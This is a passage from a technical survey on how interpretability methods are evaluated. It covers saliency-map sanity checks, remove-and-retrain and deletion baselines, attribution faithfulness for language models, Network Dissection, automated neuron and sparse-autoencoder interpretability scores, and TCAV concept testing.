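A heat map cannot explain what a network has learned if an untrained network would produce the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this on Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, beginning at the output layer, and compared the heat map after each step with the original.

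The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the input, and its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together, failed in the same way.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several randomization steps, but the signed scores lost almost all correlation with the original ones as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can stay visible even when the gradients are noise.

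In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and the maps from integrated gradients looked good enough that an analyst might have accepted them as real explanations. Some heat maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Since edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, such a map looks plausible to a person whatever the network is doing.

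*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusion about Guided Backprop, arguing that other factors can confound the comparison between a trained and a random network. For instance, if a photograph has one prominent object, maps from two very different networks may look alike because there is little else to highlight. On tasks designed to avoid this confounding, Guided Backprop and the plain gradient did equally well.

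Passing the weight-randomisation check is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful, because even a meaningless map would pass if it changed whenever the weights did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising two or three layers sharply increased infidelity but barely changed max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation can therefore be stable without containing much information about the model.

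### Retraining after removal

Tests that remove pixels have the same weakness as occlusion, in that the network may fail simply because the altered image looks strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

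Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). The experimenter uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch on the modified images. Removing the pixels that a good method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking, on three data sets and at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several noisy copies of an image, did not help either. But squaring the attributions before averaging them, or taking their variance, gave results far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the improvement,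 but they noticed that these two versions tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a deliberately bad ranking that put those 4 last. Accuracy fell early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

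ROAR's main limitation is that it tests retrained networks rather than the network the attribution explains. Suppose a network recognises cats by their ears, and an attribution method correctly highlights them. Once the ears are removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the whiskers, and its accuracy will stay high. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue is gone, so they recommend testing several levels of removal.

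Later work found a second problem, which is that ROAR seems to favor smooth attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, Guided Backprop and a version of SHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and three other methods did find important pixels, but smoothing the maps of one of these methods improved its result.

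Song, Cha and Seo (2023) confirmed the suspicion in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered heat maps without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about how the model decides, yet they often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three data sets, and the same bias appeared in a variant of the test called ROAD. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing a compact region destroys more of it than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Some differences between methods' ROAR scores may therefore reflect the shape of their maps more than their faithfulness.

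### Looking for a better baseline

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it replaces the model under study. The alternative is to keep the model and fill in the missing pixels in a better way. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, filling in the pixels with baselines such as black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one baseline to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable baseline.

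The choice of baseline in the deletion test can change which attribution methods do best, even for a linear model, *f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*. Setting pixel *i* to 0 lowers the output by *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, which is the score that occlusion and integrated gradients assign to it. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by *w*ᵢ/2 on average, which depends only on the gradient *w*ᵢ. Picard and colleagues proved that occlusion and integrated gradients are among the optimal methods for the deletion test with the zero baseline, and that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal with the noise baseline.

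Insertion scores ranked the methods more consistently across 11 baselines, but this consistency was not a sign of quality. An insertion test starts with the baseline alone, and 80% of the score came from steps where the image was still very unlike the training data. The test therefore favours whichever method makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps.

A good baseline would remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to the training images. None of the baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and filling the holes with a generative model did not solve the problem. For most baselines, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image contained only the baseline, so these baselines were not neutral. They suggest generating an image for each network that brings all the activations in its second-to-last layer to zero. This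 gave a better compromise between the two goals than existing baselines.

### High scores by another route

Even if the regions an attribution highlights control the network's output, they may do so in the wrong way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) searches directly for the heat map with the best insertion score. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the resulting maps scored 0.849, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But they were fragmented and noisy, and they did worse than Grad-CAM on deletion (0.207 against 0.139, where lower is better).

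To find out where the high scores came from, Zhang and McMillan took each intact photograph and switched off the channels that most supported the prediction, one after another, until the prediction's probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised maps kept 79% of their score on one network and 82% on another, whereas maps from existing methods kept 36 to 46%. The partial images from the optimised maps were therefore producing the right answer largely through channels that the network had not depended on for the full photograph. Starting from an entirely black image, the same optimisation could also make convolutional networks output a requested class for 93 to 100% of the classes tried.

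Zhang and McMillan reduced the problem by blocking any step of the search that would move the network's activations further from their values on the intact photograph. On ResNet-50, the insertion score fell to 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's, and only 42% of it remained after the channels were switched off. They note that their check can put the network in an unnatural internal state by switching channels off, and that no threshold separates an acceptable result from a bad one. A version of the check for transformers, which removes image patches instead of channels, did not clearly distinguish the optimised maps from those of established methods.

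### Counting the words that remain

Removing words from a text can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers therefore use a softer test for language models that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this test favors methods that give every word a high score, whether or not the scores are faithful, because more of the text is kept and the output changes less.

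On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while several gradient-based methods kept about 20. The random scores had higher sufficiency than those methods, at 0.132 against less than 0.09 (in this version, higher is better). Huang and Chan's own attribution method scored 0.138 but kept 62 words.

They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction of the text, and they repeat the comparison for fractions from 5% to 95%. With this control, random scores had the worst average sufficiency on both language models tested. On comprehensiveness, however, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when they kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the methods had put the most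 important words in the wrong order or the models needed a lot of context to do the task.

### Comparing with a known answer

The surest way to check an explanation is to test it on a case where the right answer is known. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, applied LIME to a decision tree that identified which of 12 copyists had written part of a medieval Bible. The tree's rules were short enough to read. For one sample, LIME ranked all the features used by the relevant rules at the top and correctly showed which of them supported the prediction. Yet the linear model behind the explanation fitted the tree poorly, with an *R*² of 0.13 (1 would be a perfect fit). When they overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, LIME's explanation became wrong but the fit rose to 0.39, so users who chose between the two explanations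 by *R*² would have picked the wrong one.

Large networks rarely have readable rules to check an attribution against, but an experimenter can change something inside them and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. They trained a small classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using SAE features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and scored 116 of the features with several attribution methods. Then they strengthened one feature at a time in the language model and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

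SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but correlated only weakly with the size of the measured effects (0.20 to 0.28). None of the three could predict whether strengthening a feature would make the model more positive or more negative. Agreement among methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, because they may share errors. However, the attributions explained the classifier, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because the classifier relied on features that GPT-2 makes little use of.

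Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had come from. When they added an opinion to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature changed by the edit above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only opinion word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance, although GPT-2's preference had shifted in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. They suspect that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

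### Choosing a test for a purpose

Better experiments can remove some of the disagreement between tests, but not all of it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, calculating infidelity from these single removals and the other two measures from each attribution's two highest-ranked inputs:

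| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one measure. The example has no noise, unusual input or calculation error, so the disagreement must come from the measures.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. It is generally agreed that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a heat map or a list of words could mean that the output depends on the highlighted parts, that those parts are enough to produce it, or that the scores predict the effect of a change. Anyone testing the explanation must first choose which of these claims to test, which altered inputs to compare and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues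 think these choices should depend on how the explanation will be used.

This argument explains why sufficiency and comprehensiveness will continue to conflict even if researchers fix all the faults in the tests. Some disagreements do come from such faults. For example, a test that gives a better score for blurring a map or keeping more words is faulty whatever the purpose.

Their main example is credit, where lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which take the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference applicant and divide it among factors such as credit history. The lender would then name the factors with the largest shares.

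The notice should show applicants where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a much stronger applicant.

Choosing how to divide the score among factors is harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Credit history and credit use each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice limited to the top two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it.

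Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would get any credit for the penalty. Occlusion likewise gives 0 to both inputs of min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement for the Shapley ranking, but conclude that a lender who uses it must justify why a factor's share of the score should decide which reasons an applicant sees.

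## Measuring how many neurons and features have a readable meaning

An attribution explains one output. To measure how readable a whole network is, researchers count the units that respond to something people can name. The count depends heavily on how close a match they require and which of a unit's activations they look at.

### Matching units with labelled concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this count for convolutional networks. It combined several collections of labelled images, most of them labelled pixel by pixel, and compared every unit with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

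For each unit, a program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. It then enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. If *M* is the set of marked pixels in an image and *L* is the set of pixels labelled with a concept such as "dog", the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union (IoU):

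IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

Both sums run over all the images. Suppose there are only two. In the first, the unit marks 200 pixels, a dog covers 600, and 150 pixels belong to both. In the second, the unit marks 100 pixels, a dog covers 400, and no pixels belong to both. The total intersection is 150 pixels. The union is 200 + 600 − 150 = 650 pixels in the first image and 100 + 400 = 500 in the second, so the IoU is 150/1,150, or about 0.13.

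Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. The threshold is this low because even a selective unit can have a low IoU, since each unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. If sky covers 10% of the pixels, a unit that marks only sky scores about 0.5/10, or 0.05. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so fifty dog detectors count as one.

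Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. Human raters agreed with a description that a person had written earlier for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of these 194 units, while a second group accepted the human description for 91%. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the collection had too few labels for simple colours and textures, and the method counts a unit as unreadable if it responds to something nobody labelled.

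### The same accuracy with fewer readable units

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts more often than random mixtures of units do. They rotated the 256-dimensional activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of the original units.

A rotation loses no information. For example, rotating two units with activations *d* (for dogs) and *c* (for cars) by 45 degrees gives *u* = (*d* + *c*)/√2 and *v* = (*c* − *d*)/√2. The new unit *u* responds equally to dogs and cars, but the next layer can still recover the dog signal, because (*u* − *v*)/√2 = *d*. If the next layer is adjusted to do this, the rotated network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, so its accuracy is also the same. Yet the rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

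Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even if one has far fewer readable units, so researchers have to measure readability separately from accuracy. The experiment also shows that training had lined up individual units with concepts far more often than chance would. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, reaches the same conclusion.

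Single neurons can be much easier to interpret than random directions, but they are not necessarily the best parts of a network to study. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components gave a fuller account of what the network does, and people found them easier to interpret.

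### Replacing people with a similarity measure

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score that needs no list of concepts. It automates a test that Zimmermann and other colleagues ran with people in 2023. Participants saw one set of images that activated a unit strongly and another set that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The 2023 study cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units from nine vision models, with 30 participants for each unit.

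The automatic version uses DreamSim, a program trained to rate the similarity of two images as people would. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a new image *q* and a set of example images *E*, and let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples. The program computes

Δ(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻)

for both new images, *q*⁺ and *q*⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

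*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*⁺) − Δ(*q*⁻)])

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 0 to exactly 0.5. The constant α is the only part that Zimmermann and colleagues fitted to human answers, using 5% of the rated units. The score for a unit is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of new images.

The score's correlation with the human results was 0.98 for averages over whole models and 0.80 for single units. Because the human results were noisy, even a perfect measure could have reached only about 0.82 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether the score could predict results for new units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and gave them to 236 participants, who did much better on the high-scoring units.

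Because their method needed no paid human raters, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The model averages were all between 0.80 and 0.91, and GoogLeNet, an older network also known as Inception v1, had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less readable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. The same pattern appeared while a ResNet-50 network was training, as its score jumped to about 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suspect that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replace them with more complicated ones.

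A unit can score high even if it has more than one meaning. If its strongly activating examples include both cats and cars, a participant can still match a new picture of a car to them. The main results also cover only the extremes of each unit's range, so a high-scoring unit may be hard to understand at moderate activations.

### Descriptions that predict activations

Nobody has labelled texts with everything that a language model's neurons might respond to. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used GPT-4 to describe what each neuron responds to. GPT-4 read passages along with the neuron's activation on each token, then wrote a short description. A language model acting as a simulator used only this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The simulation score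 is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8, but its description covers only the kind of word that appears third. A simulator using that description might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is then 0.61, because the description misses the kind of word that appears fifth. Predicting 10 instead of 8 for the third token doesn't affect the correlation, which ignores scale.

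Few of the GPT-2 neurons that the OpenAI team studied scored well. A common explanation was that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading theory of why this happens is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. Three concepts can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, this gives 1 for that concept and −½ for each of the others, which a ReLU sets to 0. If the first two are present together, each gives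 ½ instead of 1. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but neither neuron has a single meaning.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that units in wider layers tended to be more readable. Superposition would predict this, because features share units less when a layer has more of them. The researchers caution that wider layers also differ in other ways, such as their depth in the network.

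### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts correspond to directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation *h* as a sum of a few learned directions, provide one. An SAE computes

*z* = ReLU(*Vh* + *c*)  and  *ĥ* = *Uz* + *d*

where *V*, *U*, *c* and *d* are learned. Each column of *U* is one direction, called an SAE feature, and *z*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is active. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

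‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ

The first term makes the reconstruction *ĥ* accurate and the second keeps most of the *z*ᵢ at zero. Ideally, an SAE with three features would find the three directions in the example above, and each feature would respond to one concept. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used an SAE to turn a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. A rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

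SAEs for larger models can have millions of features, and simulating each one token by token takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five scores that take less. For the detection score, a judge model is given a description of a feature and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. This requires one answer per passage instead of one per token. For fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Another score rates how well people or models can describe how changing the feature affects the output. Some features that are hard to describe by their inputs scored well on it.

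On these scores, SAE features were much more interpretable than neurons, even when the comparison used only the most active neurons. But in vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in interpretability between the original units and the features of two kinds of SAE.

The detection score depends on which passages the judge sees. Suppose a feature responds only to Colorado but its description is "US states". The judge reads 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones, one of which mentions Utah. It gets 99 out of 100 right. If the random passages are replaced with 50 that mention other states, the judge gets only 50 right, which is no better than guessing. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) therefore tested descriptions by searching for sentences that closely resemble the activating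 ones but do not activate the feature. Such sentences refute bad descriptions more often than random text does, and automatic descriptions tend to be too broad.

### Readable features in random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. They cite, among other work, Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on random transformers and found that the features scored about as well on automatic tests as features from trained transformers. They compare the problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures, because they had run so many comparisons that some were bound to succeed by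 chance.

A likely reason is that the structure comes from the text. Even in a random network, the word "dog" produces different activations from "tax", so an SAE can find a feature that responds only to "dog". That feature is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. In vision, the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues trained also scored above chance before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. A readability score is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained network's score for comparison.

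Readable features may also leave out much of what the model does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a language model's real activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, although an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that he thought SAEs could be useful despite imperfect reconstruction.

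Readable features and neurons can also be tested on practical tasks. In 2025, Nanda's team reported that SAE features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the neurons needed no labels. Still, anyone who has labelled examples and only wants a detector has little reason to look for a readable feature first.

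### From 1.7% to 90%

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unreadable, but researchers have recently questioned that premise. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a transformer's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE features.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, recalls that the 2023 project at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of a newer language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

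The two percentages measure different things. The 2023 project tested whether an automatic description could predict a neuron's activations, whereas the new estimate is about how many jobs a neuron has. A neuron may have only one job even if a short description doesn't predict its activations in detail. Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the figure. If every neuron had one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, every pole would have a single job even though no neuron did.

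The choice of threshold also matters, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has a single meaning depends on which activations the investigator ignores as too weak, and on whether steam engines count as part of the same subject. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata regards any single score as a rough indication.

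Better tools explain another part of the gap. An audit tool listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at earlier words, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a similar example from Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely after two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron did not mention John. When Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to the output, they found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

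Cammarata's best evidence that the model affects how many neurons are interpretable comes from vision. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. Cammarata now thinks that the famous neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape they share.

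Nobody has separated these causes for language models. The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much more readable the neurons themselves have become.

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which partly justifies concentrating on strong activations. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

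Using descriptions of these neurons, a judge model could tell activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is the easier version of the test, without close counterexamples. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best have undone.

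*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, quotes several other researchers who were less impressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal computation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 90% figure, since someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

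testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the problem of which prompts researchers study. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody has tried, and a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text might do something else there.

The most detailed reply so far, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports how many neurons 23 models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model down to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if nearly all of them have a readable meaning, that is far too many for a person to follow.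 The study did not test the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do so by labelling neurons.

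## Explaining with named concepts, found afterwards or built in

Neurons and SAE features come without names, so an investigator has to work out what each one responds to. The investigator can also start from a concept that already has a name, such as stripes, and test whether a network relies on it. They can look for the concept post hoc in the activations of a trained network, or build a network that has to compute its answers from named concepts.

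### Testing a concept with examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records the network's activations for both at one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction *v* is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.

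For each zebra picture *x*, a program calculates how fast the zebra score *h* rises as the activations *a* move along *v*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it rises:

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

TCAV = (number of pictures with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of pictures)

Suppose the layer has two units, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four zebra pictures are (2, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (−3, −4). The values of *S* are 2, 0.6, 0.3 and −5. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4, regardless of how large the effects are. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based tools, describes a variant that averages *S* instead. Here the average is −0.525, which suggests that stripes count against "zebra" overall.

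Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they could check which cue each one used. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether a network relied on the object or the caption. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. Heat maps did much worse. Fifty people who looked at heat maps from two of the networks identified the more important cue 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

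### When the score misleads

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if both are random. If the part of the network above the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so a meaningless direction has an even chance of a perfect score. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier about 500 times, each time with different random pictures, and test whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots had a high score as a sign of a zebra, but the score failed this test.

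Passing the test shows an association is consistent, but not that it is strong. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.56 would pass however much the individual scores varied. The test also can't detect problems with the concept examples, because they stay the same in every run. When Kim and colleagues made a "CEO" direction from photographs and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the direction had picked up suits and ties.

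Related concepts can also have similar directions, as brown hair and black hair do. Suppose a network's zebra score depends only on the first of two units, so its gradient is always (1, 0), and stripes have the direction (1, 0). If many of the example pictures of "savanna" contain zebras, the savanna direction might be (0.6, 0.8). *S* is then 0.6 for every picture, so savanna gets the same perfect score as stripes. Kim and colleagues recommend training the classifier on one concept against alternatives, such as stripes against dots and mesh. This helps rank the concepts that the user thought of, but the network may still be relying on one that the user didn't list.

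A surprising score can still be useful. One network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, and TCAV gave a relatively high score at level 1 to a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. The network did often mistake level 1 for level 2.

### Present in the activations, but perhaps unused

The classifier in TCAV is a linear probe, so its accuracy indicates how easily a concept can be read from a layer. Kim and colleagues could read colours accurately from every layer of a network, while the accuracy for objects rose in later layers. But a probe can succeed even if the network ignores the information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites studies in which probes recovered information from randomised word representations, and others in which probes found features that a model did not use for its task.

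Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *a*, giving *a* + γ*v*, where γ sets the strength, and measures the effect on the output. The direction may come from a probe, from the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, or from an SAE. If the output changes as expected, the direction can influence the model, but this does not show that the model normally uses it.

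For example, let *f* = *a*₁ + ReLU(*a*₂ − 5), and suppose *a*₂ is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise. A probe can read the concept from *a*₂ with perfect accuracy, and adding 10 to *a*₂ raises the output by 5 or 6. Yet on ordinary inputs *a*₂ doesn't affect the output, because it stays below 5. Switching *a*₂ between 0 and 1 would reveal this, since the output would stay the same. An intervention is therefore better evidence about normal behaviour if it keeps the activations within their usual range.

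### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the user may not know which.

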